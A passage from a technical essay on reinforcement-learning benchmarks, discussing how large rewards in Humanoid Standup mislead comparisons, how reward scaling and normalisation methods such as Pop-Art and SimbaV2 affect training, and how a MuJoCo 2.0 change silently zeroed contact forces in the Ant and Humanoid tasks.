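| Holen and colleagues, threshold for solving the task | 130,000 | 0.39 to 0.42 m |
| Holen and colleagues, summed gradients | 136,210 | 0.41 to 0.44 m |
| Holen and colleagues, reward-weighted gradients | 145,710 | 0.43 to 0.46 m |
| Holen and colleagues, highest in the text | 152,000 | 0.45 to 0.48 m |
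| Tanaka and Mahmood, highest | 216,170 | 0.65 to 0.68 m |

None of these is close to the 1.4 metres of a figure that stands throughout.

Holen and colleagues trained one PPO policy with several workers, each running in its own copy of the environment, and compared ways of combining the workers' gradients, which are the adjustments to the network computed from each worker's data. The usual method sums the gradients. Their new methods give more weight to workers with higher rewards or higher losses. On Humanoid Standup, averaged over at least ten runs, the reward-weighted method scored 7 percent higher than plain summing. The difference is 9,500 points, equivalent to a little under 3 centimetres of average torso height. The impact cost can remove up to 10,000 points from an episode, so a lower impact cost could in principle explain the whole difference, although contact forces that large on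 every step are very unlikely.

They also counted how many episodes each method needed to reach 130,000 points, their threshold for solving the task. The reward-weighted method needed 1,519 and plain summing needed 2,009. But at 130,000 points the torso is on average 0.4 metres off the ground, less than a third of standing height. The comparison therefore shows which method learned faster to raise the torso that far, not whether either learned to stand. The EnvPool page lists score thresholds for most of the MuJoCo tasks but none for Humanoid Standup, so researchers who want one have to choose it themselves, and the large scores make it easy to choose one that is too low.

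Very different behaviour can also produce the same average height. A return of 152,000 could come from a figure that sits or crouches at about 0.45 metres for all 15 seconds, or from one that stands for 4 seconds and lies on the floor for the other 11. Because the published number is an average over training runs, it could also come from a set of runs in which about a quarter learned to stand almost immediately and the rest never got up.

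That last possibility is realistic. Tanaka and Mahmood trained each algorithm 100 times on each of 59 tasks, changing only the seed, and found that results often fall into two separate groups. On pendulum-swingup, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite, 30 percent of the PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. Version 5 of Humanoid Standup returns the torso's vertical distance from its starting position at every step, so a researcher could easily separate all of these cases by reporting the share of steps on which the torso was above 1 metre.

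Tanaka and Mahmood's highest return, 216,170, implies an average torso height of at most 0.68 metres, so the torso must have been at full height for less than half of any episode that earned it. Training time may be part of the reason. They trained PPO for 10 million steps and SAC for only 1 million. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) collected its Humanoid Standup data from SAC policies after 2, 10 and 50 million steps, so even the least trained had twice as many steps as Tanaka and Mahmood's SAC policies. Those policies also received a reduced set of observations. The standard set in version 5 has 348 numbers, of which only 45 are positions and velocities. The rest include the inertia of each body part and the contact forces on it.

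The low ceiling affects Tanaka and Mahmood's measure of how much runs vary, which divides the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a task's results by the gap between the worst and best possible returns. They considered the possible returns too hard to work out for the MuJoCo tasks, so they used the lowest and highest returns they had observed. For Humanoid Standup, the highest observed return corresponds to a torso that averages less than half its standing height. A spread of 50,000 points is 26 percent of the observed range, but only 12 percent of the range from lying still to standing throughout, which is about 36,000 to 468,000 by the formula.

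## Multiplying the reward by a constant: the experiments of 2017 and later remedies

An apparently easy fix for rewards as large as Humanoid Standup's is to multiply every reward by a constant, say 0.01, before the learning algorithm uses it. Researchers call this constant a reward scale, and papers using DDPG often set it to 0.1. It is meant only for training, so a paper should still report returns in the task's original points. Rescaling final scores to average over tasks is a different operation.

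Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is better, though adding a constant can, as the survival bonus in the running tasks shows. If one policy earns 5,000 points and another earns 4,000, a factor of 0.1 turns these into 500 and 400. But in practice the factor changes how well neural networks learn, sometimes so much that they learn nothing. This is because learning algorithms have fixed settings that don't adjust when the rewards grow or shrink, such as the learning rate, which sets how far the network's weights move in response to an error.

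### How larger rewards change the updates

DDPG, TD3 and SAC train a critic to estimate future reward by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and a target. If the rewards and the critic's estimates are both multiplied by c, the targets are also multiplied by c, and the squared error by c². *POISE* (2026), which proposes a way to make learned controllers smoother, proves this for TD3. It adds that the result concerns only the error and does not imply that training proceeds the same way apart from scale.

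Multiplying the reward by a constant changes the path of training because it affects the network's layers differently, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. Updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the targets, which is appropriate because its weights must grow in the same proportion. Updates to the lower layers depend on the error multiplied by the last layer's weights. Both grow with the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples these updates, even though the lower layers don't need larger weights.

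A critic with only two weights shows the effect. Its estimate is w × θ, where θ is the weight in the lower layer and w is the weight in the last layer. The learning rate is 0.01, and the estimate starts at two thirds of the target at every reward scale.

| | Rewards × 0.1 | Rewards × 1 | Rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |
| Estimate before the update | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
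| Change in w | 0.2 to 0.201 | 2 to 2.01 | 20 to 20.1 |
| Change in θ | 1 to 1.0002 | 1 to 1.02 | 1 to 3 |
| Estimate after the update | 0.201 | 2.05 | 60.3 |

One update reduces the error by 5 percent with the original rewards and by 1 percent with rewards ten times smaller. With rewards ten times larger, the estimate overshoots and the error triples. No single learning rate makes the third column behave like the middle one. Dividing the learning rate by 100 would bring the change in θ back to 0.02, but w would then move a tenth as far as in the middle column when it has ten times as far to go.

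Most deep learning code reduces this problem by using Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a constant factor largely cancels. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam seemed to cancel out many differences of scale in an agent playing Atari games. With plain gradient descent, the same kind of agent scored about as badly as random play, whatever the learning rate.

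Adam doesn't remove the problem entirely. It adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant was 0.001 in the Atari agent. A gradient of 0.00001 therefore moves a weight by only 1 percent of the normal step, so very small rewards can still greatly slow learning.

Very large rewards can slow learning because high value estimates take longer to reach. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, however large the error is. Suppose the last hidden layer has 64 units that each output about 1, and the learning rate is 0.001. One update to the last layer can then raise the estimate by about 0.064. Reaching the good hopper's value of 250 takes about 3,900 such updates, and reaching the value of 46,800 for a figure standing in Humanoid Standup takes about 730,000. Changes in the lower layers reduce both counts, but many training runs last only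 about a million steps.

PPO also puts a fixed cap on the total size of each update. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) shows how this cap can interfere with learning, using a simulated network of ten computers. The experiment subtracted constants between −0.5 and 1.5 from the reward instead of multiplying it. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of an endless episode by 100. The critic's errors became so large that the cap shrank the policy's updates along with the critic's, and learning became highly ineffective. Multiplying the rewards by a large factor also increases the critic's errors, so it could cause the same problem.

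### Reward and randomness in SAC

SAC is an exception to the rule that a constant factor leaves the best policy unchanged, because it maximises the reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy). The temperature, α, sets the weight of the bonus. Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the balance between reward and randomness as dividing α by 10.

SAC's ideal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the critic's estimate for that action and α is the temperature. If there are two actions with estimates of 2 and 1, and the temperature is 1, the policy picks the better action 73 percent of the time. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises this to 99.995 percent, and dividing them by ten lowers it to 52 percent.

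In *Soft Actor-Critic*, the paper that introduced SAC, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) fixed the temperature and adjusted the reward scale for each task. They found that the policy was almost uniformly random and failed to exploit the rewards when the scale was too small, and was nearly deterministic and explored too little when it was too large. They described the reward scale as the only SAC setting that needed tuning.

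### The two 2017 experiments

Before SAC, the arguments about reward scale mostly concerned DDPG. Duan and colleagues had multiplied all rewards by 0.1 to make DDPG more stable, and later papers copied the factor. Riashat Islam and Peter Henderson were joint lead authors on two 2017 papers from McGill University that tested this scaling.

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, trained DDPG on Hopper and Half-Cheetah and averaged five runs for each setting. Rescaling the rewards did not improve DDPG on either task. On Half-Cheetah, the original rewards gave much higher returns than rewards multiplied by 0.1, the factor two earlier papers had reported as best. Islam and colleagues also complained that papers often gave only tables of final DDPG results, without learning curves, which made it hard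 to see the effect of the reward scale.

They used a reward scale of 0.1 by default in their other DDPG experiments, which compared network sizes, batch sizes and learning rates. On Half-Cheetah, those comparisons therefore used a scale that had lowered scores in their own test.

Henderson and colleagues multiplied DDPG's rewards on the same two tasks by factors from well below 0.01 up to at least 10, again with five seeds. They ran each factor with and without layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network layer to a standard average and spread. On Half-Cheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the factor was below 0.01. Layer normalisation changed how the factor affected the results, which they took as a sign that the sensitivity comes from deep networks and gradient-based training. Beyond that, they found no consistent pattern across tasks and factors. In their supplement,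 they report that factors of 1 and 10 often worked well, and they recommend tuning the factor whenever a paper uses DDPG as a baseline.

One of Henderson and colleagues' default settings may have contributed to the failure at small reward factors. They penalised large weights in the critic with a fixed coefficient of 0.01. A reward factor of 0.01 makes the critic's squared error 10,000 times smaller, but the lower layers still need weights of the same size, so the penalty on those weights does not shrink. The penalty could then outweigh the error and push the weights towards zero. Henderson and colleagues did not test this explanation.

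Both papers found that a factor of 1 is usually a reasonable choice, and neither supports 0.1 as a general rule. Their conclusions differ on whether the factor deserves attention, probably in part because they tested different ranges. Islam and colleagues tried only commonly used values, while the clearest failures in the other paper came at extremely small ones.

The programs also differed:

| Setting | Islam and colleagues | Henderson and colleagues |
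|---|---|---|
| DDPG code | From the Q-Prop paper | OpenAI Baselines |
| Hidden layers | 100, 50 and 25 units | 64 and 64 units |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 |
| Default reward factor | 0.1 | 1 |

Programs meant to implement the same algorithm can score very differently. Henderson and colleagues ran three DDPG programs on Half-Cheetah with the same settings, including two hidden layers of 64 units. The Baselines program averaged 4,198 points, the Q-Prop program 2,771 and the rllab program 1,573. Given this 2.7-fold difference, there is little reason to expect multiplying the reward by a constant to have the same effect in each program.

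### How little five seeds settle

Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. Both papers report the same test, in which researchers trained TRPO ten times on Half-Cheetah, changing only the seed. They divided the runs at random into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves were far apart. A t-test, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which a reader would normally take as strong evidence that the two groups had used different algorithms. On Hopper the same procedure gave p = 0.18, which is not significant.

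The reported p-value makes the split look rarer than it was. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided split has a 1 in 126 chance (about 0.008), five times the reported figure. A t-test also assumes that results cluster around one average, and it can mislead when some runs succeed and others get stuck. Even so, a researcher who ran five seeds of a baseline and five of a new method could have drawn these two groups and published the difference as an improvement.

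The finding that DDPG stops learning at very small factors is more believable than any ranking of the moderate ones, because the failure is large and there is a mechanism that predicts it. It is less clear whether 10 is better than 1 on Hopper, where Henderson and colleagues' DDPG results had a 95 percent confidence interval from 607 to 2,370 points at the default factor.

### Rescaling the targets during training

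Henderson and colleagues wanted a more principled approach than choosing a factor by hand, and pointed to Pop-Art ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets"), which van Hasselt and colleagues had published the year before. Pop-Art was designed to replace a crude fix in the DQN algorithm, which clipped every reward in Atari games to between −1 and 1. Clipping made one learning rate work for many games, but it also changed the agent's objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost is worth up to 1,600 points and eating a pellet far fewer, but after clipping both were worth 1.

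Pop-Art leaves the rewards alone and normalises the critic's targets. The critic's estimate is σ × (wh + b) + μ, where h is the output of the lower layers, w and b belong to the last layer, and μ and σ are the current average and spread of the targets. For each new target Y, the program does the following:

1. It moves μ and a running average of Y² a small fraction β towards the new values, and calculates σ from them.
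2. It replaces w by wσ/σ′ and b by (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′, where μ′ and σ′ are the new average and spread, so that the critic's estimates stay exactly the same for every input.
3. It trains wh + b towards the normalised target (Y − μ′)/σ′.

Suppose wh is 3, b is 0, μ is 0 and σ is 1, so the estimate is 3. A run of large targets then raises μ to 20 and σ to 10. The second step changes wh to 0.3 and b to −2, and the estimate is 10 × (−1.7) + 20 = 3, as before. Without this step, the estimate for the same state would have jumped to 50.

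Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with the lower layers' updates divided by σ². The division cancels the quadratic growth described earlier and still lets the last layer adapt to the targets. The normalised targets also stay within fixed limits (±100 if β is 0.0001), however large a reward is.

A small experiment tested the second step on its own. A network learned to convert binary numbers up to 1,023 into their values, but every thousandth example had a target of 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent needed a small learning rate to remain stable on the large targets, so it learned slowly between them. Normalising without preserving the estimates allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but the error on the small numbers jumped after each large one. Pop-Art avoided these jumps at the same higher rate.

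Across 57 Atari games, the typical gradient size spanned more than six orders of magnitude with unclipped rewards, almost four with clipping, and fewer than two with Pop-Art. The effect on scores was mixed. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 games, and the median improvement was only 0.4 percent. In Time Pilot, it learned to pursue the valuable mothership and scored lower than the clipped agent, which shot at any enemy. Pop-Art can make learning work at the true scale of the rewards, but making the critic easier to train doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) later extended the method to single agents that learn many tasks at once.

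### Tuning SAC's randomness automatically

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) removed the need to choose a reward scale to control how random SAC's policy is. The right value for a hand-picked temperature, α, depends on the size of the rewards, which differ between tasks and grow during training as the policy improves. In the newer version, the user instead sets a target entropy, or amount of randomness, and the program adjusts α to keep the policy near it. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, α rises when the policy is too deterministic and falls when it is too random, and most current SAC programs work this way.

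If the rewards become ten times larger, the policy starts to favour its best actions too strongly, its entropy falls below the target, and α rises until the balance is restored. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023), which applies SAC to an underwater robot, says that the reward scale therefore needs no tuning. That is true of the balance between reward and randomness, but the critic's targets are still ten times larger, so the problems with learning rates remain.

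### Normalising rewards in PPO, SimbaV2 and FlashSAC

PPO implementations commonly divide each reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of returns. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) says that PPO and other recent on-policy algorithms normalise by episode returns. If discounted returns in Humanoid Standup had a standard deviation of 10,000, the reward of 467 for a step of standing would become about 0.05.

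The divisor changes as the policy improves, so the same step can earn a different training reward later in training. This does little harm in PPO, which discards its experience after each round of updates. An algorithm that reuses old experience has to store the original rewards and divide them when it learns from them. Otherwise, its stored rewards will be on different scales.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought this kind of scaling to SAC. Their algorithm, SimbaV2, keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards, G, and divides each reward by the larger of two numbers:

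scaled reward = r / max(√(variance of G + ε), largest G so far / G_max)

Here ε is a tiny constant and G_max is the highest return the critic can represent. (As printed, the update for G keeps only a fraction 1 − γ of the previous sum at each step. With γ = 0.99 this would forget almost everything, so it is probably a misprint for γ.)

Dividing by the first number gives the returns a spread of about 1. The second keeps them within the fixed range of possible returns over which SimbaV2's critic predicts probabilities. If that range ends at 5 and a good policy gets a discounted return of 1,000 with a spread of 50, dividing by 50 would give 20, far outside the range, whereas dividing by 1,000/5 = 200 gives 5. Without this limit, Lee and colleagues saw training collapse on some easy tasks, where steady high returns make the spread shrink. They do not subtract the average reward, because shifting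 rewards can change the best policy in tasks that end early.

SimbaV2 also rescales each weight vector to length 1 after every update, and it rescales the signals between layers to length 1. This keeps the size of each update relative to the weights about the same throughout training.

Lee and colleagues trained SimbaV2 without its reward scaling, using three seeds per task, to see what the scaling contributed. The scores below are normalised so that 1 on the MuJoCo tasks equals TD3's performance.

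| Benchmark | Tasks | With scaling | Without scaling | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (Gym tasks) | 5 | 1.617 | 1.395 | −14% |
| DeepMind Control Suite, easier tasks | 21 | 0.874 | 0.852 | −3% |
| DeepMind Control Suite, harder tasks | 7 | 0.729 | 0.712 | −2% |
| MyoSuite | 10 | 0.847 | 0.840 | −1% |
| HumanoidBench | 14 | 0.776 | 0.735 | −5% |
| All | 57 | 0.892 | 0.852 | −4% |

Scaling helps most on the Gym tasks, where reward sizes vary most, as the mechanism would predict. The evidence is not conclusive, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two MuJoCo scores overlap slightly. SimbaV2 scored well above TD3 even without scaling, so most of its advantage has other sources.

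*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward formula in an algorithm for training robots quickly on graphics processors. The algorithm also limits the size of the weights, signals and gradients. Instead of choosing an entropy target for each task, it calculates the target from a standard deviation of 0.15 for each number in the policy's action. This gives a target of about −0.48 per number, or −1.4 for Hopper's three motors and −8.1 for Humanoid's seventeen. Standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.25 led to similar final scores.

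FlashSAC beat PPO and other strong algorithms on more than 60 tasks in ten simulators with almost the same settings throughout. However, Kim and colleagues added reward scaling and the new type of critic together when they tested individual components, so the results do not show how much each contributed to the gain.

### Tests of changed scales in 2026

In *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied the rewards of Catch, a very small game, by seven factors from 0.001 to 1,000 to test how far rewards can change before learning fails. The main subject was Disco103, a learning rule that was discovered by automated search and keeps a memory of its own training. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 at all seven factors, with twelve seeds each. When Luo held its memory at zero, it reached 0.8 only at factors from 1 to 1,000.

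A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, scored 0.002 when rewards were multiplied by 1,000, and 0.996 with Pop-Art added. Both versions scored close to zero when the rewards were very small. This may be partly because Luo's A2C has an entropy bonus with a fixed weight of 0.01. Rewards a thousand times smaller than usual could easily be negligible beside this bonus, which Pop-Art does not change.

Catch has a few discrete actions and a best possible return of 1, so these limits don't transfer to running tasks. The experiment still shows that normalising the critic's targets can fix a reward scale that is too large without fixing one that is too small.

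SAC can also still need its reward scaled. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a physical four-legged robot for research, reports that SAC learned poorly on the robot with a reward factor of 1 but learned consistently across seeds with a larger one. A simulation with 30 seeds confirmed that the larger factor made learning faster. Each of the 2017 experiments used only five seeds per setting.

*Reward Inflation* (2026) found that deliberately changing the reward scale can improve scores. Inflating the rewards by 2 percent as training progressed raised SAC's normalised score on eight MuJoCo tasks by 18.5 percent, and an adaptive version raised it by 35 percent. The paper's explanation is that larger recent rewards give recent experience more weight. Increasing the learning rate by the same 2 percent instead made SAC much worse. TD3, which has no temperature parameter, also benefited, but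 SAC's larger gains may come partly from its sensitivity to reward scale.

### What a per-task scale does to a comparison

A reward factor chosen separately for each task gives an algorithm an advantage that its competitors may not have. In a table of settings from earlier papers, Henderson and colleagues list reward factors of 1 or 0.1 for most DDPG experiments and none for TRPO, PPO or ACKTR. Haarnoja and colleagues reported that the first version of SAC, which used a reward scale tuned for each task, outperformed earlier algorithms. Some of that lead could have come from the tuning.

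Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an algorithm from a fully specified algorithm, which has all its settings fixed. SAC with one reward scale on Hopper and another on Humanoid is therefore two different fully specified algorithms. A table that puts both results in one row shows what SAC can achieve when its reward scale is tuned for each task, which is a fair comparison if the other algorithms in the table were given the same chance to be tuned.

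Tuning can also raise the reported score by chance. If a researcher tries five scaling factors on Half-Cheetah with five seeds each, the averages will differ even if all five factors are equally good. Henderson and colleagues' DDPG average of 4,198 had a standard error of 606, and the best of five such averages can be expected to lie about 700 points above the true value. A competing algorithm that the researcher ran once with default settings gets no such boost.

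Searching for the best factor also uses experience. Testing five factors with five seeds each takes 25 training runs, but a learning curve for the best factor shows only five of them, so the algorithm appears to have learned from a fifth of the experience the researcher used.

Patterson and colleagues recommend two separate experiments. The first chooses the settings and checks that the best value is not at the edge of the range tried. The second runs the chosen settings again with new seeds to measure performance. On average, this removes the 700 points gained by luck. It does not remove the extra experience, which a paper can only report.

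Henderson and colleagues hoped for algorithms that need no such tuning, and FlashSAC comes close to that. On the graphics-processor simulators, Kim and colleagues used task-specific settings for its competitors but a single configuration for FlashSAC, apart from the discount factor, so the tuning there favoured the competitors. A single configuration can still be tuned to the benchmark, though, if its designers chose it after seeing scores on the same tasks.

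## The missing contact forces in Ant and Humanoid

A task's reward can also change unintentionally. When researchers upgraded to MuJoCo 2.0, released in October 2018, all the contact forces in Ant and Humanoid read zero, which changed both tasks without changing their names.

In June 2019, pratikac told Gym's developers on GitHub, in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, that 84 of the 111 numbers in Ant's observation stayed at zero through 100 episodes of random actions, although the ant was touching the ground. Those 84 numbers were contact forces, with three forces and three torques for each of 14 bodies, counting the ground as one. The first 27 numbers were positions and velocities. Another user, AlexanderGri, replied that Humanoid had the same fault, and there contact forces make up 84 of 376 numbers.

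The rewards changed too, because the contact cost in both tasks was now always zero. A policy that moved exactly as before would score slightly higher.

### How a speed-up removed the forces

AlexanderGri found the cause in MuJoCo's list of changes. According to the release notes on *mujoco.org*, version 2.0 simulated large models up to 40 percent faster, partly by skipping computations that a given model doesn't need. From 2.0 on, the engine called mj_rnePostConstraint, among others, only when needed, which for this function meant models with force-related sensors. The function adds up the external forces on each body after the engine has solved the contacts.

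Gym's tasks had no such sensors and read the forces from the array where the function stores its results. The array still existed, so the code ran without an error and returned zeros. The engine still solved for the contact forces with the ground, because it needs them to move the body, and skipped only the later step of totalling them.

Gym's version numbers did not reflect the change because they track only a task's own code. As the user brickerino pointed out in the thread, v2 and v3 ran on either engine. Gymnasium's version history describes v2 as using version 1.50 or later of mujoco-py, the package that connected Gym to the engine, with no upper limit, so 2.0 also qualified.

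### Gym's first answer was to keep the old engine

Christopher Hesse, who answered for Gym in the thread, suggested going back to mujoco-py 1.50. AlexanderGri said Gym could keep the new engine by either adding force sensors to the model files or calling the skipped function directly. Hesse preferred the old engine unless there was a compelling reason to upgrade. AlexanderGri objected that only MuJoCo 2.0 could simulate deformable objects, which reinforcement learning papers were starting to use. Hesse answered that restricting the version would affect only Gym's MuJoCo tasks, and in November 2019 he decided to do so. Anyone who wanted to run those tasks on 2.0 would have to override the installation requirements.

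This protected future results but not those from the previous thirteen months. In a parallel report, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, users questioned a developer's decision to close the matter, because the forces are part of the reward. One participant had code that gave the same rewards as MuJoCo 1.5 for the same states, but warned that the only way to be certain was to run the exact versions a paper had used. The caution was reasonable because MuJoCo 2.0 also changed how it computes the direction of some contacts and fixed several physics bugs, so a body could move differently even with the forces restored.

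### Could the ranking of two algorithms change?

In the same month, the user DanielTakeshi asked in pratikac's thread whether anyone could still trust results from MuJoCo 2.0. Another user, tarod13, answered that comparing them with results from older engines was "pointless", but that comparisons between methods on the same engine were as valid as any others. DanielTakeshi worried that one set of papers might show algorithm X to be the best under MuJoCo 1.5, and later papers might show Y beating X under 2.0, even though X would still beat Y under 1.5.

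These two positions are compatible. The later papers would be correct about the task they ran, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that Y is better at "Ant" in general. Rankings depend on the task, as when DDPG beat TRPO on Half-Cheetah but lost to it on Hopper. Nobody in the thread tested whether the missing forces were enough to reverse a ranking, but the formulas and some published scores give an idea of how likely that is.

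The scores come from *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020), which introduced TQC, a version of SAC whose critics predict a range of possible returns and discard the highest predictions. On the old engine, TQC averaged 8,010 on Ant over ten seeds and SAC averaged 6,160. Ant caps the size of each force at 1 and the ground's six numbers are always zero, so its contact cost is at most 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 points a step, or 39 points an episode, and removing it could not close the 1,850-point gap between TQC and SAC.

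Humanoid's contact cost can be much larger, up to 10 points a step. TQC scored 9,540 there and SAC 7,760. For the missing cost to reverse that order, TQC's policy would have to lose about 1.8 points a step more than SAC's. A single steady force of 1,900 newtons, close to the weight of a 200-kilogram body, would produce a cost that large. The missing cost could reverse the order of two algorithms with close scores, but it probably wouldn't reverse this one.

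The observations are more likely to cause a reversal. An input that is always zero adds nothing to a network's output, and the weights attached to it get no gradient, so on MuJoCo 2.0 an Ant policy in effect learned from 27 numbers. The agent loses less information than the number of missing inputs suggests, because the contact forces follow from the positions, velocities and torques, and the observation already includes the first two. tarod13 thought that the loss might still make the task harder. But an algorithm that copes badly with dozens of nearly redundant inputs might do better without them, while a more robust one would gain nothing.

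### How papers handled it

Kuznetsov and colleagues warned in an appendix that Gym, up to its latest release at the time, set the contact forces to zero under MuJoCo 2.0, making results incomparable with earlier work. They stayed on MuJoCo 1.5 with the v3 tasks. Two of them, Pavel Shvechikov and Alexander Grishin, appear to be the users pshvechikov and AlexanderGri in the GitHub thread.

The choice of MuJoCo 1.5 mattered because the TQC paper also compared TQC with published scores. The scores for Augmented Random Search came from a March 2018 paper, which predates MuJoCo 2.0. Its best Humanoid score was 11,600, against 13,163 for TQC's best evaluation. On the new engine, TQC's contact cost would have been zero, and some of the 1,563-point lead could have come from the upgrade. *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which builds on TQC, repeated the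 warning and also used MuJoCo 1.5.

By contrast, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021) used Ant-v2 on MuJoCo 2.0 in *TAAC* to test a method that lets a policy repeat its previous action. In a footnote, they warned that a different MuJoCo version may give different observations and rewards, and they linked to the GitHub thread. They ran all eight methods in their comparison themselves, so it meets tarod13's condition.

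The engine could still have affected some of Yu and colleagues' rankings. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best method on that task, the averages over four running tasks were 0.92 for a version of SAC that sometimes repeats random actions, 0.90 for TAAC and 0.89 for plain SAC. Ant is one of the four tasks, so a change of 0.08 in one method's Ant score would close the gap between the top two. Their order was already uncertain, because the study used three seeds and the margins of error were 0.05 to 0.07. The main result is less likely to depend on the engine. Over all 14 tasks, TAAC averaged 0.96 and the best method that was not a version of TAAC averaged 0.78. Ant was the only one of the 14 that lost its contact forces, and a change of 1 in a method's Ant score would move its average by only 0.07.

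### The zeros return in 2022

The restriction to the old engine didn't last. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, JamesKCS (February 2022) reported that Gym now instructed users to install MuJoCo 2.1.0, and that every contact force was zero over ten million random steps on that engine. JamesKCS argued that the earlier reports should not stay closed on the grounds that downgrading fixes the problem, because users who followed the official instructions would install a version that had it.

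After another user pointed out that free licences for the old engine were now available, JamesKCS repeated the test for a million steps on MuJoCo 1.5, where the contact forces still worked. Of the 84 force values, 54 were non-zero at some point. The other 30, which belonged to the ground and to the innermost segment of each leg, stayed at zero.

All 54 reached the upper limit of 1. According to the Farama Foundation, the ant weighs 0.91 kilograms, so when it stands on four feet, each foot carries more than 2 newtons, over twice the limit. A policy could therefore use the numbers mostly to detect which parts of the body were touching the ground, and much less to detect how hard.

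### Version 4: optional in Ant, free of charge in Humanoid

Later in 2022, Gym's 0.24.0 release added version 4 of the tasks, which uses DeepMind's Python package for MuJoCo instead of mujoco-py. In the release notes, the developers promised "the same training curves" as v3. They also mentioned a contact setting for Ant that had not been applied in v3. Users could switch it on in v4, but the developers left it off because they had found that it made performance significantly worse. Ant-v4 therefore returns observations of 27 numbers by default and has no contact cost.

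That default closely matches the faulty task, Ant-v3 on MuJoCo 2.0 or later, where the contact forces and their cost were zero, so "the same as v3" was true of that task. It does not match Ant-v3 on MuJoCo 1.5, which the TQC paper used.

The evidence for leaving out the contact forces by default was weak. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of a Gymnasium bug report from December 2022, explains that the developers had compared learning with and without the forces using two different reward functions, which subtracted a contact cost only in the runs with forces. Rodrigo de Lazcano, who had worked on v4, agreed that the justification was wrong and offered to repeat the experiments.

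The objection is right about the method, but it doesn't show whether the forces hurt learning. With the default weight, the cost removes at most 39 points from an episode, so it could hardly explain a large drop by itself. If the drop was large, the extra inputs or chance are more plausible causes. Another maintainer proposed explaining the difference in the documentation instead of creating a version 5.

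De Lazcano said that v4 had repaired the missing forces, but according to Gymnasium's Humanoid page, Humanoid-v4 has a separate bug that keeps the contact cost at zero. A Humanoid-v4 policy's observations therefore include contact forces, but its reward doesn't penalize them. Ant users could restore the cost with the contact setting, but Humanoid-v4 had no equivalent.

### Version 5: the cost returns

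Version 5 came out with Gymnasium 1.0.0. It always penalizes Ant for contact and includes the contact forces in Ant's observation by default. It restores Humanoid's contact cost with the same weight and limit as in v3. Both tasks' observations omit values that were always zero even on the old engine, such as the forces on the ground itself, which leaves 105 values for Ant and 348 for Humanoid.

| Task | Engine | Contact numbers in the observation | Contact cost |
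|---|---|---|---|
| Ant v2, v3 | MuJoCo 1.5 | 84 of 111 | charged |
| Ant v2, v3 | MuJoCo 2.0 or later | 84 of 111, all zero | always 0 |
| Ant v4, default | 2.1.3 or later | none of 27 | none |
| Ant v5 | 2.3.3 or later | 78 of 105 | charged |
| Humanoid v2, v3 | MuJoCo 1.5 | 84 of 376 | charged |
| Humanoid v2, v3 | MuJoCo 2.0 or later | 84 of 376, all zero | always 0 |
| Humanoid v4 | 2.1.3 or later | 84 of 376 | always 0 |
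| Humanoid v5 | 2.3.3 or later | 78 of 348 | charged |

The Farama Foundation's announcement gives no figures for the effect of the restored contact cost on scores and refers readers to GitHub issues. It does report that removing the constant zeros made training with a standard PPO program 5 to 7 percent faster. Based on the formula, the contact cost should make the same Ant behaviour score at most 39 points lower in v5 than in v4. For Humanoid, the loss depends on how hard the figure lands. A steady force of 1,000 newtons would lower the score by 0.5 points a step, or 500 points over a full episode. That is less than the standard deviation of 1,180 across TQC's seeds on Humanoid, but as large as many improvements that papers report. Version 5 also changed other parts of these tasks, so the contact cost alone doesn't explain a difference between v4 and v5 scores.

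Different forms of Ant remain in use. *Agent2World* (2025), which generates models of environments automatically, describes Ant's observation as 27 numbers plus optional contact forces. *Calibration-risk routing for controlled world-model adaptation* (2026) uses Ant-v5 and specifies Gymnasium 1.2.0. EnvPool has a setting, `post_constraint`, that users can turn off to match the observations from before v5.

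Versions 4 and 5, like v2, specify only a minimum version of the engine. According to Gymnasium's documentation, MuJoCo's exact behaviour shifts slightly between releases because the order of its arithmetic changes. These shifts are far smaller than the loss of 84 inputs, but the task's name doesn't record them either, so a paper also has to give the engine version.

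## The same tasks in six versions, v0 to v5

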